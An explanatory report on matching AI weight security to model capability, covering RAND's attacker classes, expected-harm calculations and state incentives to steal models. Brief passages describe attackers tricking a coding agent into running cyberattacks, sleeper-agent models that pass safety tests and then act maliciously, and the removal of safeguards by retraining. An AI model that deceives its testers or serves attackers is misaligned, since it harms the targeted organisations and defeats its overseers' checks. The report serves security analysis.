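# Matching the Security of AI Model Weights to Model Capability and Lead Time

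## Model weights, attacker classes and security levels

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model, so the developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) treat protecting the weights as a matter of public safety as well as trade secrecy. Strong protection costs money, slows research and takes time to build. How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do and who might try to steal it.

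### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

Current language models are neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units joined by connections. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs are good enough. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) focuses on weights because they combine everything that is expensive about making a model, which includes data, algorithms and above all compute (the processing power used in training). It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By the estimate it used, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.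 The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its network. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights file.

The need for chips excludes some people, such as hobbyists, who cannot run a model of several terabytes at home. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how far takedown requests can limit their spread. Such requests would do little against a state that owns its data centres.

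A developer that offers a model over the internet can train it to refuse certain requests, monitor and filter what users send and receive, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. The monitoring, filters and accounts run on the developer's own servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy of the weights. Refusals are trained into the weights and remain in the copy, but an attacker can soon remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and reports that attackers can disable their safeguards by retraining the models on harmful examples. Many ordinary users lack the skill or motive to do this, but a group able to steal a frontier model is unlikely to lack either. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on protecting AI data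 centres, ranked the loss of these safeguards well above the loss of intellectual property.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a safeguard that partly survives theft, because the model never learns the material properly and the thief cannot simply recover that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Because filtering makes the model less capable in the dangerous field, it is of limited help where the same knowledge makes the model valuable.

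### Weight theft, checkpoints and distillation

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without authorisation, whether by intrusion, by an insider or through a supplier. Attackers can also steal checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training, partly so that they can resume after a failure. A late checkpoint is a working model nearly as capable as the final one, and it exists before training has ended and before anyone has tested the result.

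Distillation is training a model on another model's outputs, which copies some of its ability without taking its weights. The imitator can often get these outputs as a paying customer. RAND includes distillation among the ways an attacker might obtain a model's abilities, and warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. A developer may therefore secure its weights perfectly and still have some of the model's abilities copied. However, the developer can watch for distillation, because the imitator's queries have to pass through its own service.

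Weights also differ from the research ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to training techniques and design know-how. A stolen weight file gives an adversary a usable model at once, while a stolen technique helps it build models only if it has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Weights are also easier to defend, because a developer can keep them in a few closely watched places, whereas a technique may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. An organisation could reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its techniques.

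### Why a theft cannot be reversed

A developer may not notice that its model weights have been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If it does notice, it cannot make the copy useless, because the weights work without any further contact with the developer. This makes stolen weights different from a stolen bank card, which the bank can cancel, or a stolen password, which an administrator can change.

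Open-weight models provide the closest evidence of what happens after model weights are stolen. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse. But anyone who has already saved the file can keep using or sharing it, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. If a thief keeps the copy private, there is no public page for a platform to delete.

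RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues, who mention leaks and theft separately, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence about how often thefts occur, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

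A stolen model loses commercial value as competitors release better ones, but it keeps its abilities. If it can help someone build a weapon, it remains dangerous even after stronger models are released. Better security after a theft protects only later models.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. RAND supplied a common vocabulary for this in two matched scales, based on published material and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The attacker classes OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity") grade attacking operations by people, time, money and existing access. The security levels SL1 to SL5 grade protection by its ability to withstand the attacker class of the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also meets the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

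| Attacker class | Effort, at most roughly comparable to | Example | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic efforts |
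| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but with access | A well-known criminal group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency | SL4: likely stops most standard state operations |
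| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations |

The budgets cover only the specific operation. A state that has spent decades on tools and access does not pay for them again with each attack, and RAND cautions that for such attackers the cost of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to the cost of an additional one.

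RAND's classes describe operations, but this is easy to overlook because their names sound like types of actor. An operation by a capable criminal group belongs in OC2 if the group spends a few days on a low-priority target, and in OC3 if it commits its best people for months.

SL4 and SL5 differ both in which states they protect against and in how much priority the attacking state gives the operation, though they are often taken to differ only in the first respect. Many intelligence agencies can mount an OC4 operation and very few states can mount an OC5 operation, but the leading states carry out both kinds. According to RAND, each of them can execute standard operations more than 100 times a year, while only a handful of operations receive top priority. The same state may attack one AI company with a hundred people and another with a thousand. A developer that wants to "defend against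 China", for example, therefore has to judge how high its model is likely to rank among that state's priorities before it can choose between SL4, which protects against standard operations, and SL5, which protects against top-priority ones.

OC3 is the most mixed of the five classes, combining outside criminal groups with insiders. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, though it acknowledged that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A developer can therefore be well protected against outside criminals but poorly protected against its own staff. Such a developer has not reached SL3, which requires protection against both.

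RAND acknowledges that the scheme is a simplification. The classes mark points along a continuum, and real attackers may combine modest funds with unusual access. RAND also claims less for the higher levels. A system at SL1 "likely" stops its attackers, whereas one at SL5 has only a plausible claim to stopping most of them. The experts interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would already suffice against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are defined clearly enough to use in an argument about requirements, but it is much less certain whether a given set of measures achieves them.

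### From levels to requirements

Several developers have published policies that tie protection to what a model can do, typically by requiring protection Y if the model can do X. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Most of these policies are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

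The X in this formula is a capability threshold, a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger protection is required. One example would be the ability to substantially help a person with little training make a biological weapon, though the RSP's own thresholds are more detailed. Fixing the level in advance is meant to prevent a company from redefining danger once it has a valuable model.

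Thresholds of this sort usually rest on uplift, the increase in an actor's ability to do harm that comes from having the model. Researchers estimate it by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, for instance those with only the internet. Uplift depends on the actor, since a model that lets a novice acquire a weapon may add almost nothing for a government that has had such weapons for decades. Calling a model "dangerous" without saying who holds it is therefore not enough to determine a security level.

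RAND's scheme does not close this gap, and RAND did not intend it to. Its levels describe what a system should withstand, but they do not determine which level a given model needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made the same division in 2026, calling their own framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leaving the choice to each organisation. RAND's scheme matches an attacker class to a security level, but a developer first has to work out from a model's abilities which attackers its protection must withstand.

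It also leaves open when the protections must be in place. Lead time, the time between deciding on a protection and having it work, is short for some measures, such as configuring software, and long for others. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, focuses on requirements that organisations must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and procuring hardware. RAND also estimates that the upper security levels take years to reach. A conditional commitment assumes that Y can be in place once the developer discovers X. If Y takes years to build and X may emerge from a single training run, a developer that waits for the threshold before starting on Y will hold dangerous weights long before it can protect them.

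## How a required security level is derived from a model's capability

To derive a security level from a model's capabilities, a developer must first decide which attackers to protect the weights against. Two competing tests can guide this decision. The uplift test selects the attackers whom the model would make more dangerous, while the interest test selects those likely to try to steal the weights, whatever their reason. The tests give the same answer for many attackers and differ mainly on states, which are the most expensive to protect against. Companies often don't state this reasoning. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many safety frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

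### The uplift test

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, applies the uplift test. Its CBRN-3 capability threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because this help goes to individuals and small groups, the threshold triggers the ASL-3 Security Standard, which mainly covers non-state attackers. The next threshold, CBRN-4, covers models that can substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic expected these models to need a stronger standard, ASL-4, meant to prevent theft by states.

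For the CBRN-3 threshold, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Anthropic concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice. For CBRN-4, it considers whether the model could bring a team with the skills of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team.

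The ASL-3 Security Standard covers threats from criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees (apart from some insiders), and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic excludes them because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

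This boundary probably reflects cost as well as uplift, because a state gains the same from the weights whether it gets them through a broad campaign or a targeted one. Defences that stop criminals also stop a state that uses ordinary techniques, so covering such a state costs little extra, but defending against a targeted operation costs much more.

The testing Anthropic refers to is a follow-up assessment of whether the model is far enough from the next thresholds. In version 2.2, those thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. Anthropic kept cyber operations under review but set no threshold for them, or for surveillance or conventional warfare. In its later position on open-weight models, Anthropic ranked the use of powerful AI by authoritarian states, including for drones and surveillance, ahead of cyberattacks or biological misuse. A state can therefore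 appear to gain nothing from a model because the assessment did not cover the capabilities it would gain.

Even so, there is a good case for the uplift test. It directs effort to preventing the thefts that would change what happens in the world, and it spares the developer the much higher cost of keeping out states that would learn little from the model. A developer can also try to measure uplift, but it has no comparable way to measure a foreign intelligence agency's intentions.

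### The interest test

Supporters of the interest test base the required security level on which attackers are likely to target a model. A state may have no use for a model's knowledge of biology and still want the model for its commercial or military value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow this logic when they suggest that an organisation might choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its research ideas because it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights, not because stolen weights would be more dangerous.

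There is some evidence that commercial rivals want frontier models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused laboratories including the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. The accusation comes from a competitor and concerns distillation rather than weight theft, so it is some evidence of motive but little evidence of whether those companies, or their government, would carry out an intrusion.

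The interest test alone would require too much security. Nearly every frontier model is worth stealing to someone, because a copy spares the thief the cost of training. A developer that applied the test strictly would have to defend against states even if a theft would only let a foreign company offer a slightly better chatbot. The developer would lose money, but it can weigh that loss itself, as companies do with their trade secrets. A public requirement is justified only if the theft would also harm people outside the company.

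### When the thief is not the one who does the harm

The tests differ most when a state steals a model for commercial reasons and gains little ability to make weapons. Suppose an intelligence agency steals the weights of a model that has crossed CBRN-3 and gives them to a domestic AI company. The company's engineers need copies to run and retrain the model, so more people and machines now hold the weights. An employee may sell a copy, a criminal group may break into the company, or the company may publish a model built from the stolen one. A small group with basic technical training can then obtain the model and remove its safeguards. The state's own ability to make weapons has not changed, but the theft has led to the harm that CBRN-3 was meant to prevent.

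A state that steals model weights has good reason to keep them secret, because a leak would end its commercial advantage and might expose the operation. This makes further spread less likely, but governments do lose control of valuable digital material. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of May 2017. An agency that gives the weights to a company also relies on that company's security, which may be worse than its own.

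The uplift test gives the wrong answer here only if the developer considers only the first thief. If the developer considers everyone likely to end up with the weights, a state can count as a channel to more dangerous users even when the model does nothing for the state itself. The developer still needs the interest test to help judge how likely the state is to steal the weights. A decision about protection depends on both that likelihood and the harm that would follow a theft, which the uplift test helps judge.

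### The expected-harm calculation

Extra protection pays when the drop in the probability of theft, multiplied by the harm from theft, exceeds the cost of the protection:

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

Here p₀ is the probability of theft without the extra protection and p₁ the probability with it, over the period in which the model would be dangerous. H is the average harm a theft would cause, and C is the full cost of the protection, including money and slower research. For example, Anthropic expected the ASL-3 Security Standard to require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

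In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer is considering a $400 million upgrade to its protection against targeted state operations. It estimates that the upgrade would cut a state's chance of stealing the weights from 20% to 8%. If the state steals them, its own use of the model would cause $1 billion of harm. There is also a 20% chance that the weights would then reach other groups, which would cause $20 billion of harm, or $4 billion on average. The expected harm from a theft is therefore $5 billion. Lowering the probability of theft by 12 percentage points avoids $600 million of expected harm, so the upgrade is worth its cost.

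| Case (invented numbers) | Theft probability, before and after | Harm from a theft | Expected harm avoided | Worth $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20%, 8% | $5 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| Only the thief's own use counts | 20%, 8% | $1 billion | $120 million | No |
| The state is less interested | 5%, 2% | $5 billion | $150 million | No |
| The upgrade barely hinders the state | 20%, 17% | $5 billion | $150 million | No |
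| Less interested state, much more dangerous model | 5%, 2% | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

The second row has the same attacker, model and upgrade as the first. The answer changes only because the developer ignores what happens after the state passes the weights on. The fourth row shows that an upgrade that doesn't lower the probability of theft is a waste of money, however likely and harmful the theft is. Anyone who shares some RAND experts' doubts about stopping top-priority state operations would put many SL5 proposals in this row. The last row shows that even a small chance of theft can justify expensive protection if the model is dangerous enough.

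The result also depends on whose losses H includes. Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people outside the company, while the company pays all of C. A developer that counts only its own losses will buy too little protection, even if its estimates are accurate. This is a reason to set requirements through governments or public commitments instead of letting each company decide based on its own costs and losses.

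Developers do not yet have numbers like these for a real model. The harm from a theft may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and states do not disclose their targets. Anthropic uses a similar multiplication in its *Risk Report* (2026), without assigning a monetary value to harm. It reasons that a threat which raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half would carry about half the expected harm of the catastrophe. Companies have also said little about how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

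People who disagree about the upgrade can still use the calculation to find which figures they dispute. In the starting case, the upgrade is not worth its cost if a theft would cause less than about $3.3 billion in harm, or if it lowers the probability of theft by less than 8 percentage points.

### Judging a standard by the strongest model it covers

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the security standard triggered there applies to that model and its successors until one of them crosses the next threshold. Because capability rises during this interval while the standard stays the same, a standard that is adequate for the first model may be inadequate for a later one. The developer should therefore judge the standard against the strongest model it will cover, which is one just short of the next threshold.

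Under version 2.2 of the RSP, ASL-3 security covered a wide range of capabilities. For weapons, the range ran from a model that could help a science graduate to one that could substantially help a state programme. For AI research, it began at the AI R&D-4 threshold, when a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It ended at AI R&D-5, when AI caused a dramatic acceleration in progress and the policy required at least ASL-4 security.

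Anthropic defined that acceleration through effective compute, which combines training computation with gains in algorithmic efficiency. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was two years of such growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model that helped fit a year and a half of progress into one year would produce a roughly 200-fold increase and fall below the threshold. That model would still be very useful to any state trying to catch up in AI, though it might not help that state with weapons.

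Anthropic built in a margin. It had to show that a model under ASL-3 was "sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds, or else act as though the model had crossed them. It also planned to consider a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of other improvements had accumulated. In practice, the interval would therefore end somewhat before the next threshold. But Anthropic did not set a size for the margin, and it wrote in the policy's changelog that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely what buffer was needed. Testing also shows a developer only when the interval has ended. It adds no protection during the interval, and it helps less if the next standard takes a long time to build.

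Suppose, using invented figures, that theft of the first model to cross the threshold would cause $2 billion of harm, and that the upgrade would lower the probability of theft from 20% to 8%. The upgrade would avoid $240 million of expected harm, so the developer reasonably declines to spend $400 million on it. By the end of the interval, theft of the latest model would cause $10 billion of harm, and because states want that model more, the upgrade would lower the probability of theft from 30% to 12%. It would then avoid $1.8 billion of expected harm, so forgoing it would be a serious mistake.

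One remedy is to start the interval with the protection its last models will need, which means paying for more than the early models need. Another is to add thresholds in between, so that each standard covers a smaller range. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that earlier thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. But more thresholds mean more tests and more disputes over borderline results, and a threshold helps only if the developer knows what protection it requires. Version 2.2 named the thresholds that would end the ASL-3 interval but did not yet specify what ASL-4 security would consist of.

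The strongest model that a security standard covers may be one the developer never releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 placed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, under ASL-3 protections it had first activated nine months earlier for a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a stronger internal model that it did not plan to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models of this kind. A thief can copy the weights of an internal model as well as those of a released one, so a developer that looks only at its released models will underestimate what its standard has to protect.

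### Rivals with unprotected models

So far the calculation has assumed that a thief who fails gets nothing. But if a rival has an equally capable model, the thief may be able to steal that one because it is poorly secured, or download it because the rival has published its weights. Protection would then cost the careful developer a great deal and barely reduce the harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open models, concluding that releasing one adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

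This objection is valid, and the calculation can include it. Let r be the probability that the attacker would get an equally capable model elsewhere, and assume that a second copy does no additional harm. The benefit of protection is then multiplied by (1 − r). In the starting case, the upgrade avoided $600 million of expected harm. If r is 10%, it avoids $540 million and is still worth its cost, but if r is 50%, it avoids only $300 million and is not. If a rival has published an equal model, r is 100% and the benefit is zero.

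In footnote 17 of version 2.2, Anthropic accepted a version of the objection. It wrote that it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

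The footnote states Anthropic's reasoning openly but leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Anthropic set no figure for what counts as a small increase in risk, and it could act on a forecast about a rival as well as on an established fact. Such a forecast is difficult because the developer must judge both how capable a rival's unreleased model is and how well it is secured. Anthropic would also be making that judgement when lower safeguards would save it money and time.

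Another model weakens the case for protecting a developer's weights only if it is already openly available and equally capable in the dangerous field. If a rival will publish such a model in a year, protection still prevents a year of harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reflects this by reserving the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier and proposing lighter measures for those well below it. The argument against protection is therefore strongest for developers that trail the frontier and weakest for the leader, which has no equal until a rival catches up.

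When several developers each reason this way, they can make the wrong decision as a group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three companies hold equal models. A state tries to steal from each independently, with a 20% chance of success at an unprotected company and 8% at a protected one, and at least one success leads to $5 billion of harm. If only one company pays $400 million for protection, the chance that the state gets a model falls from 48.8% to 41.1%. That avoids $384 million of expected harm, so the upgrade isn't worth its cost. If all three pay, the chance falls to 22.1%. That avoids about $1.33 billion of expected harm for a total of $1.2 billion, so the upgrades are worth their cost.

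Stelling and colleagues saw the same danger in existing policies. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lead them to collectively weaken their standards over time. Each company can justify lower safeguards by pointing to another's, and the lowest level then becomes normal even though no one has argued that it is safe.

The reply to this objection is that a standard states what would suffice if everyone adopted it, not how much one company would achieve by following it alone. Anthropic wrote version 2.2 with this in mind, calling its approach "exportable" and saying that it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt the safeguards. The *Risk Report* distinguishes marginal risk, which a company's models add to the risk other developers' models already pose, from absolute risk, which would exist across the industry if every developer had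 similar models and practices. A security level derived from a model's capability addresses absolute risk. Rivals' unprotected models affect whether one company should bear the cost of that level, but they do not make a lower level safe.

A company may be in the awkward position of publishing a security standard that it would not follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the older policy presented some industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. In version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. This change makes the policy more candid, but Anthropic no longer commits itself to the security level it recommends.

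Wide adoption can also change the required level. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends calibrating security at its most demanding threshold to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies or states inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A developer would then need to know which attackers had joined the regime, which wanted the model, and what they could do with it.

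## Why attackers' interest grows with a model's strategic value

An attacker's interest in a model depends on the model's value to that attacker, which changes as models improve. A state can attack the same developer with a standard operation (OC4) one year and a top-priority operation (OC5) the next. If a model becomes valuable enough for the state to make it a top priority, the developer needs SL5 where SL4 used to be enough. This can happen even if the state's hackers are no more skilled and the developer's defences have not weakened.

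### The attacker's calculation

On average, a state gains from an operation when the value of the weights times the chance of getting them exceeds the cost:

s × V > K

Here s is the operation's chance of success, V is the value of the weights to the state, and K is the cost of the operation. K includes the staff and hacking tools the state could have used on another target, and the sanctions or retaliation it risks if someone traces the theft to it. If more than one kind of operation passes the test, the state does best with the one that has the largest surplus, s × V − K.

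The following example uses invented values and chances of success, but its costs are the upper limits of RAND's classes, $10 million for a standard operation and $1 billion for a top-priority one. Against SL4 protection, a standard operation succeeds 2% of the time and a top-priority one 40% of the time. SL5 protection cuts these chances to 0.5% and 5%.

| Case (invented numbers) | Value to the state | Surplus, standard operation | Surplus, top-priority operation | Better choice | Chance of theft |
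|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL4, early model | $1 billion | $10 million | −$600 million | Standard | 2% |
| SL4, value up tenfold | $10 billion | $190 million | $3 billion | Top-priority | 40% |
| SL5, same model | $10 billion | $40 million | −$500 million | Standard | 0.5% |
| SL5, value up tenfold again | $100 billion | $490 million | $4 billion | Top-priority | 5% |

In the first two rows, the state has the same hackers and the developer has the same defences, but the chance of theft rises from 2% to 40%. The state switches to the more expensive operation once the model is worth about $2.6 billion, because raising its chance of success by 38 percentage points is then worth the extra $990 million. A developer that reuses its last model's estimated probability of theft for the next one could therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty.

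In the third row, SL5 protection makes a top-priority operation likely to fail and therefore not worth its cost, so the state falls back on a standard operation that almost never works. After another tenfold rise in the model's value, the top-priority operation is worth its cost again. SL5 still holds the chance of theft to 5%, but it no longer deters the state from trying.

Real states don't choose targets by calculating their dollar value. RAND estimates that each leading state gives only a handful of operations top priority, which suggests that places on that list are the scarce resource. To get top priority, a model has to outrank secrets such as missile designs and diplomatic cables, so its value relative to them matters more than its absolute value. The costs in the example may also be too high for a state that already has the tools and access, and with a lower K the state would switch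 at a lower value. It could also repeat a standard operation instead of switching. Ten independent attempts with a 2% chance each would have about an 18% chance of at least one success, although a defence that stopped the first attempt would probably stop similar ones.

A valuable model may also be easier to steal. Developers run popular models on rented chips in many data centres, and *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, cites this spread as one reason weights are at high risk while a model is in use. More customers can therefore raise s as well as V.

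Governments can raise K by making the consequences of theft worse for the thief. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important proposed measure. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, but the company would gain little directly from a deterrence strategy.

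### What a stolen model is worth to a state

A stolen model has commercial value because the thief can use it in products and industry without having paid to train it. Every answer still takes chip time and electricity, so *CloakLM* goes too far in arguing that a competitor could run stolen weights at negligible marginal cost and eliminate the owner's advantage entirely. A firm could reduce these running costs by using the stolen model to train smaller models that need far fewer chips, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

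A model's military and cyber value depends heavily on timing. A model that can find unknown software flaws is most useful to an attacker before defenders use a similar model to find and fix them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, treats the months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones as preparation time for defenders. A state that steals the closed model can start attacking during those months. State hackers already want such abilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that a group it linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations in 2025, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

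A model can also speed up the development of its successors. The Cipher Brief's article argues that unreleased models built to automate AI research or produce training data would help Chinese developers create their next generation. A model's strategic value could suddenly rise tenfold this way, because an improvement that customers barely notice may let it do research work that previously needed an engineer. Tests of weapons uplift don't measure this source of value. The gains could also compound, since a state can use its improved models to improve the next ones.

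Finally, a state can gain by denying a rival the benefit of its model. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests and later behave maliciously, and the Cipher Brief's article warns that China could use such methods against models meant for American infrastructure or defence. A saboteur can alter the weights or the training process without taking a copy, so defences that only look for large outgoing transfers would miss the attack. The value of sabotage grows with the victim's reliance on the model and does not fall when a similar model is available for free.

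One stolen copy can serve several of these purposes, because an intelligence agency can use the weights and also pass them to the army or a national company. V is then the sum of all their gains. A company that steals the weights for its own products has only the commercial gain to weigh against the cost.

### Open-weight models as a substitute for theft

A state that can download a slightly weaker model gains only the difference between the two models when it steals the stronger one. V should therefore measure that difference, which depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models.

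Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months in general ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was about as large as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

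These estimates may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of public and private benchmarks, suggests that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months would be closer to seven or eight. The private tests may overstate the gap, because some testers use outside hosting companies that may run the open models badly.

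The lag in cyber ability appears longer. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and matched one released almost seven months earlier on a simulated attack on a company network. For most of 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months. AISI cautioned against using its result to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared a newer open model, GLM-5.3, with closed ones and found a lag of six to seven months.

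A model that lags by only a few months can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart tested an earlier open model from Moonshot, Kimi K3, on a benchmark that requires models to build working attacks on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, while Kimi K3 scored 32%. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski note that ordinary users don't get the models without these safeguards, but a thief would.

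A substitute for the model can reverse the attacker's decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the $10 billion model protected at SL4 has an open-weight competitor worth $8 billion to the state. The state then gains only $2 billion by stealing the model. A top-priority operation would lose $200 million on average, so the state goes back to a standard operation. If the competitor is worth only $5 billion, a top-priority operation would net $1 billion on average, so the state goes ahead with it.

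Open models weaken the claim that interest grows with value, but don't refute it. If they always provide 80% of the frontier's value, another tenfold rise in that value increases the gain from theft from $2 billion to $20 billion, far above the level at which the state switches. Open models then postpone the switch, and prevent it only if they close the gap faster than the frontier gains value. The published lags also compare open models with closed models already on sale, so a thief who takes an unreleased model gets a larger lead than those lags suggest.

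### Distillation, hiring and stolen methods

Distillation costs much less than a state intrusion. The most detailed official account is a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hide where requests come from. They conclude that this gave the companies much shorter development times and lower training costs. Some details are doubtful. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

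Distillation gives an imitator less than the weights would. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in smaller models, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest exploits. This is plausible because a closed service may refuse such requests, leaving the imitator without examples to learn from, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

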